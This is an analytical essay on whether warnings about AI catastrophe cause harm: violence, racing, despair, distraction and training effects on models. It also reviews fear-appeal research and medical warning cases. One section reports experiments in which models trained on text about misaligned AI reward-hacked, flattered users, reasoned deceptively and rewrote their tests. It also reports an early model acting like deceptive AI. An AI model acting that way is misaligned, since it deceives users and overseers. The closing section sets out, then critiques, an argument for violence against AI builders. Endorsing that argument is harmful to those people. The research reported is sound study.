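Some frightened or angry people are more likely than others to endorse violence. *Political anger fuels support for violence mainly when voters feel ignored* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 1,713 US adults that Monique Mitchell Turner and colleagues conducted in the weeks around the 2024 presidential election. Participants rated their anger about the election from 0 to 100. They also said whether they thought people like them had any say in what the government does and whether officials cared about their opinions. The researchers measured support for undemocratic acts ranging from closing polling stations in opposition areas to threats and political violence.

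Support for all of these rose steadily with anger among people who felt ignored. Among those who thought the government listened, support was slightly higher at moderate levels of anger but not among the angriest. Turner suggests that people who trust lawful channels act on their anger through them. The study measured each person once, so it shares the weakness of the research on technological fear. It also concerned an election, which few people experience as they would a threat to their lives.

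Other findings fit the pattern. The UC Davis team followed the same people from 2022 to 2023 and found that those who reported having given up on politics had become more supportive of violence. *Two kinds of political alienation pull support for violence in opposite directions* (Hedrih, 2026) reports a survey in four European countries that linked support for violence to the feeling that one's group is shut out of society, although people's feelings about politics could strengthen or weaken the link. The Lowy Institute draws a parallel with the Luddites, skilled workers in nineteenth-century England who first asked for negotiation and regulation. Some turned to breaking machines only after these efforts had repeatedly failed.

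If this is right, a warning is more dangerous when it includes the claim that nobody in power will listen. AI companies, like campaigners, send that message when they describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, which they do constantly. In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports experts' view that describing AI this way can create desperation.

#### What the attackers wanted

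The recorded attacks had several motives, and few clearly involved fear of extinction. Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman, reportedly over a data centre dispute. The same night, an anarchist cell allegedly sabotaged electrical equipment near Bourges, France, cutting power to arms factories. Italian police had recently detained a follower of Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber", who attacked people connected with technology between 1978 and 1996. A German group, Vulkangruppe, burned power cables in Berlin. Lubrano's list of these incidents shows how broad the category of anti-technology violence is. Kaczynski argued that industrial society had escaped human control and was unfit for people, an idea that long predates current warnings about AI.

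Local and anti-government grievances can also overlap. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* cites a criminal affidavit about a suspect who had allegedly been in touch with an "ultra-religious and anti-government" group whose worries included data centres using up communities' water. It would be a mistake to count such a case against people who publish estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

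The Altman case is the clearest candidate for violence motivated by fear of extinction, because of the document that police say the accused, Moreno-Gama, was carrying. But warnings were not the only influence. Lubrano reports that Moreno-Gama had apparently taken inspiration from Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health insurer's chief executive, and that Moreno-Gama had spoken of "Luigi'ing" company heads in a podcast interview. Admiration for an earlier attacker may matter a good deal. In *The “folk hero” narrative surrounding Luigi Mangione increased Democrats’ support for violence*, Dolan (2026) reports evidence that the events around Mangione's arrest raised Democrats' support for violence against Republicans. The defence also claims that Moreno-Gama had acute psychosis, which is another possible cause.

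The Zizians are poor evidence that warnings of extinction lead to murder. Journalists use this name for a small group on the fringe of the Bay Area's rationalist community, where many people worry about AI, and have linked the group to six deaths between 2022 and 2025. Prosecutors charged several people associated with it. Fear of AI had helped draw the group's leader to that community, but the dead were a landlord in a dispute over rent, the parents of one associate, a Border Patrol agent who had stopped a car, and two of the group's own associates. Nobody has alleged that any of them died for building AI. We may learn something from the case about isolated groups with extreme moral views.

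The evidence consists of one alleged attack in which such warnings very probably played some part, and a statistical association that may or may not be causal. This shows that the harm is possible, but gives almost no basis for estimating how many attacks a further warning would add.

### Racing

A warning of catastrophe usually implies that AI could become the most powerful technology ever made. An investor or a government may believe this but discount the danger. Others may believe both and conclude that someone careful should build it first. More organisations then build AI, and each has less time to make it safe. If the warners are right about the danger, this could harm everyone alive. The complaint that warnings speed up AI development has most force among people who share the fear, because building AI sooner does no special harm if the danger is imaginary.

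There is good evidence that warnings influenced founders. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind met Peter Thiel through a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute, and he became an early investor. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later published in litigation between them, Altman wrote that it was probably impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI with others that December. A group that left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most things people can). Altman may have been teasing a critic, but he made the same connection in the 2015 email, which was private when he wrote it.

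Musk's conduct is an even odder example. In March 2023 he incorporated a new AI company, xAI, and later that month he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for six months.

It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. Modern AI advanced quickly after 2012, when a neural network won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Google was already investing heavily in AI before OpenAI existed. The largest investments came after ChatGPT, released in late 2022, attracted a hundred million users, which gave investors a commercial reason to fund AI regardless of any warnings about extinction. Warnings probably helped to create some of today's leading companies, but we can only guess whether they brought powerful AI forward by a few months or by several years.

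The best-documented precedent involving governments is nuclear. In a 1939 letter drafted mainly by the physicist Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested. The letter helped to start the American research that grew into the Manhattan Project. Germany never came close to a bomb. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because Einstein and Szilard also asked Roosevelt to speed up research, which campaigners against AI development do not do.

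The evidence that warnings about AI encourage racing is mixed. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which seems to fit the racing argument. But China had already published a plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a Go champion. Demonstrations of what AI can do may influence governments more than essays about its dangers.

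Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In a simple version, two teams know their own and each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. More safety slows a team down, so the team with the higher capability minus safety wins. The winner's system then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The teams' enmity, e, measures how much worse each considers a safe win by its rival than a safe win of its own. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a safe win by its rival as bad as a disaster.

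The trailing team can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It has no reason to do so if the value of winning that way, s − Δ, is no greater than the value of letting the leader win, (1 − e)s. Rearranging gives the highest level of safety the leader can afford:

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader can adopt a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With the same lead, the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent if enmity is 0.4 and to zero if enmity is 0.2.

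A warning can therefore do harm by persuading each side that the other's victory would be terrible. "China must not get there first" does this, which raises e in the model. A warning that nobody knows how to build the technology safely instead gives both sides a reason to stay out of the race, an option the model leaves out. Real warnings often contain both messages, and the people who issue them cannot control which one a general or an investor remembers.

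Warnings also create pressure to slow AI development. Landymore reports that in September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation letter, Amodei called on leading US companies to cooperate in slowing development, and Altman and Musk endorsed the idea. In the Politico poll, 48 per cent of Americans agreed that AI was advanced enough to justify an outright pause, while CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Any assessment of how much warnings speed up the AI race has to subtract any delay this pressure causes.

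### Despair and life decisions

People who believe they have only a few years left may become anxious or depressed. They may also make decisions they will regret if the world survives, such as leaving university, spending their savings or giving up on having children. The people at risk are those who take warnings most seriously, and many of them are young.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he did not save for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. *Forbes* reported the same year on students who had left Harvard and MIT because they feared advanced AI. At least one went to work for the Center for AI Safety, which may have been a good decision. Journalists look for striking cases, so we can't tell from these stories how many other people live differently because of AI.

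The clinical evidence is thin. In 2024, researchers in Saudi Arabia published a questionnaire study of 300 people's existential anxiety about AI in *Frontiers in Psychiatry*. More than nine in ten reported anxiety about meaninglessness. Such a high rate in a small sample may mean that the questionnaire didn't distinguish passing worry from real distress. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much warnings contributed.

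Some evidence comes from research on other threats, such as climate change. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45 per cent said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 39 per cent said they were hesitant to have children. Distress was greater among those who thought their governments were failing to respond. This suggests that a distant, collective danger can distress many young people, although the survey relied on self-reports and the respondents might also have been unhappy for other reasons.

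Ned Augenblick and colleagues tested whether people will act on a belief that the end is near. They studied followers of Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who predicted that the world would end on 21 May 2011, and offered them a choice between $5 at once and a much larger sum, up to $500, after that date. Nearly all of them took the $5. They were an extreme case, because Camping named an exact day and promised certainty. The 17 per cent of Americans who call themselves "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity do not seem to be spending their savings, which suggests that many of them hold this belief fairly weakly.

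Whether these decisions are harmful also depends on whether the warning is correct. Someone who gives up a pension to spend more time with their children loses little if the world does end. The distress a warning causes is a harm either way, as it is when a doctor gives an accurate diagnosis.

### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 many researchers objected that talk of extinction was drawing attention away from harm that AI already does, such as helping to deny someone a loan because of their race or making fraud cheaper. If journalists and legislators have limited attention, the people who suffer from this harm would be worse off.

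In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines chosen at random from different sets, which covered AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. They then answered questions about how much various risks concerned them.

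Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained the greater concern in every group. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, the headlines very probably caused the difference in fear of catastrophe, and with so many participants a large distracting effect would have been hard to miss. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 fits this result, because Americans were much more worried about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

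However, a few headlines cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, and a parliament's time is limited in a way that concern is not. Before Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals complained that the organisers had put speculative dangers ahead of people already affected by AI. They may have been right about the summit, but the executive order on AI that President Biden signed the same week covered discrimination and workers' rights as well as the most powerful models. Nobody has shown that governments as a whole did less about present harms because of warnings about extinction.

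### Text about AI that turns on people

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of text. Much of this text is about AI, including novels, news reports and warnings in which AI deceives or kills people. Developers later train the model to play the part of a helpful AI assistant. If it has learned from this text that AI assistants secretly want power, it may play the part that way. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, described this possibility in a 2025 essay and called it "self-fulfilling misalignment". Misalignment means that an AI pursues aims its developers do not want. Such behaviour would harm users first, and it would harm everyone if the system were very powerful.

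Models can learn behaviour from descriptions alone. In *Taken Out of Context* (2023), Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements about invented chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answered in German, but gave them no examples of Pangolin's answers. When asked to respond as Pangolin, a model often answered in German, provided that the training text had stated this fact in many different ways.

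Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic tested something closer to a warning in January 2025. They generated two sets of documents about reward hacking, or getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as prone to reward hacking, and the other said it was not. Neither set showed how to cheat. Models trained on the first set flattered users more, showed more deceptive reasoning, and occasionally rewrote the tests meant to check their code. The kind of further training that companies use before release removed the most serious behaviour, though some milder effects remained.

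The largest direct test so far is *Alignment Pretraining*, published in January 2026. Cameron Tice and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. They varied how much text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI was in each model's training data, then gave the models descriptions of situations and asked them to choose between a safe action and a harmful one.

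A model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 45 per cent of the time. Adding documents about misaligned AI to the training text raised this to 51 per cent, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9 per cent. Later training reduced these differences but did not remove them.

These experiments are evidence of causation because the researchers changed only the text used in training. But the models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and choosing an answer in a test differs from acting over days with access to a company's computers. The documents were also synthetic and made for the experiments, whereas a published warning is one page among billions, many of them science fiction. A single book that adds to public fear of AI is very unlikely to have a measurable effect of its own.

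There is one known case outside a deliberate experiment. In its May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of the model had sometimes acted like the deceptive AI in the company's own published research. About 150,000 transcripts from that research had ended up in the training data. Anthropic noticed the problem and corrected it with more training. The transcripts were similar to one another and came from technical work on deception, not from anyone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

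Developers choose their models' training data, so they can filter out such text or add better examples. In the 2026 experiment, adding good examples changed the models' choices much more than adding bad ones did. The company training a model is therefore much better able to prevent this harm than someone who writes an essay about extinction.

### Ranking the routes

The table ranks the five routes twice, once by the strength of the evidence that warnings can cause the harm and once by how easily an informed warner could foresee the harm at the end of 2026. A rank of 1 means the strongest evidence or the most foreseeable harm. A route can rank high on evidence even if its effect is small.

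| Harm | Evidence | Foreseeability | Main reason for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on AI systems | 1 | 4 | Controlled experiments show the mechanism, but mostly specialists know about it |
| Racing | 2 | 3 | Founders have described the influence themselves, but nobody knows what would have happened otherwise |
| Violence | 3 | 1 | One alleged attack and a correlation, both widely publicised |
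| Despair | 4 | 2 | Little clinical evidence, but common sense predicts some distress |
| Distraction | 5 | 5 | Large experiments found no such effect on public concern |

The first two routes in the evidence column are close. Someone who cares more about effects outside the laboratory could reasonably put racing first, since the experiments on training text have not shown that public warnings make any released model more dangerous. Violence comes first for foreseeability because no informed warner could overlook it after April 2026. An AI researcher who publishes thousands of transcripts of a deceptive model in 2026 can be expected to know that they might affect a model that later learns from them, whereas an ordinary journalist writing about dangerous AI in 2023 could not have been expected to know this about an article.

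## What public health research says about frightening messages

Health campaigners have long frightened people on purpose, with pictures of diseased lungs and wrecked cars, and psychologists have tested the effects since the 1950s. They use the term "fear appeal" for a message that tries to change behaviour by describing a threat in frightening terms. Many warnings about AI fit this definition. Studies of messages about smoking, tooth decay and other health risks are the largest body of controlled evidence on how frightened audiences react, but they can't be used to estimate how many people an AI warning will help or hurt.

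### How frightening messages are thought to work

The field began with an experiment that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953. According to Allen's summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, they divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into four groups. Three groups each heard a different version of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on dental hygiene, and the fourth served as a control. All three versions contained the same facts and advice. The strongest emphasized pain, disease and bodily damage, the moderate one described these dangers in a factual tone, and the mildest rarely mentioned them.

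Students learned the facts equally well from all three versions of the lecture, but a week later the mildest had changed their habits most. Janis and Feshbach counted the students who had moved towards the recommended practices and subtracted those who had moved away. The net gain was 36 per cent for the mildest version, 22 per cent for the moderate one and 8 per cent for the strongest, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Students who had heard the mildest version were also the most resistant to a later argument against its advice.

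Janis and Feshbach thought the strongest lecture left students tense and that its reassuring advice did not relieve the tension, which gave the students a motive to ignore the threat or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions they identified: people stop thinking about the topic, avoid or forget the message, or become aggressive towards the person delivering it. This aggression usually means rejecting the speaker's arguments, which is very different from the violence that critics of AI warnings fear.

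Other researchers soon found the opposite. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* describes a study in which Howard Leventhal and colleagues persuaded more Yale students to get free tetanus shots with a very frightening message than with a moderate one. In another of Leventhal's tetanus experiments, from 1965, frightening booklets made students keener to be vaccinated, but a campus map and a request to plan a time had much more influence on who got the shot. About 28 per cent of the students given the map and the request were vaccinated, compared with 3 per cent of those who were not given them.

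In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain the conflicting results. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* sets out the model's steps. For example, a woman might read a leaflet saying that radon, a radioactive gas, may be seeping into her house.

1. She first judges the threat. How bad is lung cancer, and how likely is she to get it? If the danger seems trivial or remote, she throws the leaflet away.
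2. If the threat seems serious, she judges her efficacy. Would better ventilation remove the gas (response efficacy), and could she arrange and pay for it (self-efficacy)?
3. If she answers yes to both questions, she tries to control the danger and orders a radon test.
4. If she answers no to either, she tries to control her fear instead. She may decide that the leaflet exaggerates, avoid the subject, or get angry with whoever sent it.

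The model predicts that raising the threat helps people who feel able to act and makes people who don't more defensive. It is hard to test by observation alone, because almost any reaction can be interpreted as controlling either the danger or the fear. To test it properly, researchers have to vary both threat and efficacy and then observe what people do.

### What the experiments show

The largest synthesis is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

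The frightening messages had a modest positive effect, averaging d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). The average person in the frightened group was more compliant than about 61 per cent of the comparison group; with no effect, the figure would be 50 per cent. In the 71 samples where researchers asked people how afraid they were, the messages raised fear by a much larger d of 1.00.

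Messages had a larger effect when they told people that the remedy works or that they could carry it out (0.43) than when they didn't (0.21). The effect was also larger for one-off actions, such as a vaccination (0.43), than for actions that people must repeat, such as exercise (0.21). Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. The estimated difference was −0.05, but it came from only 21 samples and could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.34 to 0.24. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals backfired.

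Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, had reached a much less favourable conclusion. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured actual behaviour, and just six studies qualified. In these, a stronger threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31). When efficacy was low, the estimated effect was negative, though not quite statistically significant. Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies have shown that their programme raises efficacy.

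The two teams disagree mainly about which studies should count as evidence. The larger analysis includes many studies that measured only attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. It also compares messages with and without an efficacy statement across studies that differed in other ways. Moreover, a listener may feel capable of acting without being told so. The smaller analysis avoids these problems, but it includes only six studies, too few to show whether a negative effect is real.

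Individual experiments in the larger collection also conflict. In one by Self and Rogers, the more threatening message had an effect of −0.55 on people the researchers had led to doubt that they could cope, and 0.64 on people they had encouraged to think they could. But in a tetanus study by Ordoñana and colleagues, the effect was about the same with an efficacy message (0.52) as without one (0.59). Each of these figures comes from fewer than fifty people.

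The dispute resumed in 2018, when Gerjo Kok and colleagues criticised what they called the false belief in fear appeals. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* notes that their article drew many replies, and that health organisations are also divided. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. By the end of the exchange, both sides agreed that threats do little for people who feel unable to act, but they still disagreed about whether threats make such people behave worse.

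*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, leaving out studies that measured only attitudes. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.31. The effect was about twice as large when the message said that the remedy works (0.35) as when it gave no such information (0.18). Telling people that they could carry out the remedy made no detectable difference.

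This contradicts *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, a review of six earlier meta-analyses, which concluded that information about self-efficacy is especially important. The question remains open because Bigsby and Albarracín found only one experiment that had varied the two kinds of efficacy information separately. Their data also give little support to the idea that frightening messages generally backfire. Even messages that called the recommended action difficult had a small positive average effect (0.09), though it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

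The evidence that frightening messages change behaviour is still weak. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study checked whether people got vaccinated. That study found no difference in tetanus vaccination between people shown a frightening flipchart and people shown one without the fear appeal.

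### The 1995 pill scare

Experiments rarely last long enough to show whether a warning does harm, but two official drug warnings affected whole populations. On 18 October 1995 the Committee on Safety of Medicines, which advised the British government, wrote to doctors and pharmacists about seven brands of contraceptive pill. New studies suggested that these "third-generation" pills carried about twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein as older pills. Newspapers and broadcasters reported the news before many doctors had received the letter, so frightened women rang surgeries that had no information to give them.

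The risk doubled, but from a low level. In *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (2007), Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues explain that about one in 7,000 women on the older pills had a clot, compared with two in 7,000 on the newer ones, a relative increase of 100 per cent but an absolute increase of one in 7,000. About 1.5 million women were taking the newer pills. If these are yearly figures, the letter concerned a little over 200 extra clots a year, only a few of which would have been fatal. Pregnancy carries a higher risk of clots than either type of pill.

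The committee had advised women not to stop taking the pill before they saw a doctor, but many stopped anyway. Abortions in England and Wales had been falling since 1990, but in 1996 there were about 13,000 more than the year before. Gigerenzer and colleagues estimate that there were about as many extra births. The timing makes the scare the most likely cause of the jump in abortions, but the scare may not explain all of it, because abortions stayed high in later years.

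A 2000 study of British general practice records by Richard Farmer and colleagues found no significant fall in clots among pill users after the warning, even though most of those on the newer pills had switched away from them. Yet the danger was probably real, since a much larger 2015 study by Yana Vinogradova and colleagues also found a higher risk with the newer pills.

It is therefore hard to blame the committee for warning at all, since women had a right to know about the risk and an older pill was an easy alternative. The fault was in how it gave the warning. The committee could have reported the same finding with much less harm if its letter had reached doctors first, given the risk as one extra clot per 7,000 women, and pointed out that pregnancy is riskier.

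### The warning on antidepressants

The American warning about antidepressants is harder to judge. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began warning the public that these drugs might make some children and adolescents suicidal. In its analysis of 24 trials with about 4,400 young patients, 4 per cent of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2 per cent of those on a placebo. None of the patients killed themselves. In October 2004 the FDA ordered manufacturers to add a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to adults under 25.

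Antidepressant use among young people fell well below its earlier trend. Robert Gibbons and colleagues reported in 2007 that the youth suicide rate rose 14 per cent between 2003 and 2004, and suggested that the warnings had deprived depressed teenagers of treatment. Critics replied that most of the rise came before the boxed warning and before the largest fall in prescriptions.

Christine Lu and colleagues made a more careful attempt in 2014, using the records of 11 health plans. They projected the trend from before the warnings and compared it with what happened afterwards. By the second year, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 per cent below the projection, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were 22 per cent above it. The number of suicides did not change. Catherine Barber and colleagues objected that these poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, since they include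 accidents and leave out overdoses of common painkillers. They said other data showed no rise in attempts.

Researchers still disagree about the warnings' effects. In 2024 Stephen Soumerai and colleagues reviewed the studies with the strongest designs and concluded that the warnings had reduced care for depression and increased suicides among the young. Glen Spielmans and colleagues had defended the warning in *Duty to Warn* (2020), arguing that randomised trials are better evidence than trends in national statistics, which many other things can affect. Youth suicide also rose for a decade after 2007, while antidepressant prescribing was recovering, which is hard to explain if too little prescribing was the main problem.

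The warnings very probably reduced treatment, but they have not been shown to have increased deaths. If they did, their wording was again partly to blame. The boxed warning stressed the danger of the drugs, and the FDA did not add until 2007 that depression itself raises the risk of suicide. The agency wanted doctors to watch young patients closely in the first weeks, but many prescribed less instead, and studies found little sign of closer monitoring. Better wording might not have prevented this, because a doctor who worries about being sued has a reason to avoid any drug with a suicide warning, however balanced the warning is.

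In both cases the frightened person could act immediately by stopping a medicine or never starting it. Efficacy was high, so fear led to action, as Witte's model predicts, but it was often the wrong action. A warner therefore has to consider what an alarmed person can most easily do, even if the warning recommends something else.

### Is it acceptable to frighten people?

Some researchers object to fear campaigns even when the campaigns work. In *Fear Appeals in Social Marketing* (2004), Gerard Hastings, Martine Stead and John Webb argued that experiments make these campaigns look more effective than they are, because participants have to look at messages they could ignore at home. They also listed side effects that experiments seldom measure. The people most at risk may become chronically anxious, while people outside the target group may become complacent. Better-off people tend to respond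 more than poorer people, so a campaign may widen the health gap between them.

Positive messages, which critics of fear appeals often recommend, are hardly more persuasive than frightening ones. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about the benefits of preventing disease were more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. But the advantage was tiny (a correlation of 0.03) and came mostly from studies of dental hygiene. The case against frightening people therefore has to rest mainly on ethics.

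Nurit Guttman and Charles Salmon, also writing in 2004, raised concerns about consent and blame. A surgeon needs a patient's permission to operate, but a health campaign can put a photograph of a tumour at a bus stop without asking the people who will see it. Messages about personal responsibility may also encourage people to look down on those who fall ill. A campaign that presents people who work on AI as the cause of everyone's death can likewise encourage others to look down on them.

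Ronald Bayer and Amy Fairchild defended fear campaigns in a 2016 article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. They argued that public health officials are responsible for whole populations, and that preventing many deaths can justify causing some distress. They still considered stigma and harm to vulnerable people serious drawbacks. Anti-smoking campaigns best support their case. In 2012 the CDC ran television advertisements in which former smokers showed what smoking had done to their bodies. The advertisements also gave a telephone number for help with quitting. Tim McAfee and colleagues estimated that the campaign led 1.6 million more smokers to try to quit.

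Bayer and Fairchild's defence of fear campaigns requires good evidence that frightening people prevents harm, which anti-smoking campaigners have and AI campaigners lack. But the objections to frightening messages are mostly to using fear as a tool. A doctor who reports a bad scan result frightens the patient without running a fear campaign, because the fear comes from the news. The same is largely true of someone who calmly publishes a 20 per cent estimate of catastrophe. A campaigner who picks the most terrifying image available because it will spread does need the kind of justification that Bayer and Fairchild give.

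### An AI warning in front of an audience

The nearest thing to a test of an AI warning was an event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what listeners thought before and after.

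About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and the median is the midpoint of the range the middle person chose, so it could only move in jumps. The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

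The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed their estimates most. Nine raised them and none lowered them. This group also gained the most confidence in its answers. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimate and 2 lowered it, which could easily be chance.

The study has serious limits, most of which Kestin and Soares acknowledge. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median estimate at the start was 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. The study had no comparison group. People answered the same questions twice in one evening, with the speaker in the room, and may have given the answer they thought he wanted. Soares also co-wrote both the study and the book. Nobody checked whether the new estimates lasted a week, or asked whether listeners felt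 hopeful, frightened or able to do anything.

The result still helps in judging warners. An hour with a persuasive speaker probably changed some people's estimates, and those who knew least became more worried and more certain. People new to a subject are less able to notice what a speaker has left out, so a warner who addresses them has more influence and needs to take more care.

### Applying the research to AI

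Raising people's estimate of a risk does not ensure that they act on it, and it is much harder to say what a worried person should do about AI than about tetanus. A health warning usually recommends something that the listener can do alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree to stop building superhuman AI, which no reader can bring about alone. Readers can easily write to a legislator, so their self-efficacy may be high, but they may reasonably doubt that the letter will make any difference. According to Bigsby and Albarracín, a message most needs to support the belief that the remedy works. An honest warner may not be able to promise that it will. Lobbying also has to continue for years, and fear appeals have had only half as much effect on repeated actions as on one-off ones.

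Fear appeals have had small average effects on topics comparable to AI catastrophe. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, those about the environment and society had an average effect of 0.06, compared with 0.52 for vaccines, other diseases and weight. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a somewhat larger effect of 0.24 for such topics. Their collection also includes a 1965 experiment by Fredric Powell on support for nuclear fallout shelters. Strong messages about a threat to the listener's family worked better than mild ones (0.84), but for a threat to the nation the difference was practically zero (0.01). The groups had only 28 and 24 people, so the experiment only weakly suggests that people may respond less to a danger everyone shares.

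Stories may make a shared danger feel more personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people use an AI system to help them write a story about their own lives, involving cuts to science funding in one experiment and a cyberattack on satellites in another. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Support for action rose by 0.54 for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding. A vivid account of an AI catastrophe could therefore make people feel threatened without changing what they want the government to do.

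More frightening language probably would not help much either. If a very frightening message about disease works no better than a moderate one, "everyone will die" may not persuade many more people than "this could be a disaster." This inference is uncertain because the experiments did not test threats as extreme as human extinction.

Efficacy also varies widely between listeners. Witte's model predicts that a senator who can propose a law will act on a strong warning, while the same warning may lead a student with no influence to despair or stop listening. The student may feel more capable as part of a movement, but most of these experiments did not test that.

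The idea of defensive denial is harder to apply to warnings about AI than to warnings about smoking. Psychologists can call it denial when a smoker says that cigarettes are harmless, because the danger is beyond doubt. But experts still disagree widely about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so someone unconvinced by a warning may be controlling their fear by denying the danger, or may have noticed a weak argument. Warners who assume that critics are in denial will not learn from their criticism.

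No trial has measured the behaviour that matters most, such as whether warnings lead companies to build safer systems or governments to regulate them well. The existing trials also can't rule out rare and terrible reactions. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no backfire in group averages for attitudes, intentions and everyday actions. Even if every study they analysed had recorded violence, 27,372 participants would be too few to reliably detect a reaction that occurs in fewer than about one person in 9,000, and a popular book or viral letter about AI can reach millions.

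## Whether a high estimate of catastrophe justifies violence

We can't use studies of average reactions to judge the rare listener who concludes from a warning that he ought to attack somebody. Many critics of AI warnings say this listener has at least reasoned correctly. In their view, anyone who believes AI will probably kill everyone must, to be consistent, approve of violence against the people who build it.

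### The argument

The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, published soon after the attack on Altman's home, accepts that campaigners who condemned the attack sounded sincere, but describes their beliefs as "an ideology with no logical ceiling on justified action". It traces the problem to utilitarianism, the theory that we should do whatever produces the most welfare overall. It argues that the worse the harm, the more extreme the response a utilitarian can justify, which raises the question of what believers should do once petitions and elections have failed.

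Zvi Mowshowitz's *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026) collects blunter versions from social media. One person wrote that anyone who expects AI leaders to cause human extinction must consider assassination justified. Another said that believers who refuse to use violence are cowards.

The argument is stronger without utilitarianism, because nearly everyone agrees that people may use force to stop a killer. It then goes like this:

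1. If AI companies carry on, AI will probably kill everyone.
2. The people who run and staff those companies are responsible for the threat, so they have lost their usual right not to be harmed.
3. Harming a few people is not out of proportion to saving everyone.
4. Peaceful efforts will not stop the companies in time.
5. Violence would make the catastrophe less likely.
6. When all of this is true, a private person may use violence.

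A high estimate of catastrophe supports the first premise and makes the third easier to accept. It does not support the claim that violence would help. The Dossier asks what believers should do when peaceful methods fail, but it never explains how an attack would stop AI development.

### The ethics of defensive force

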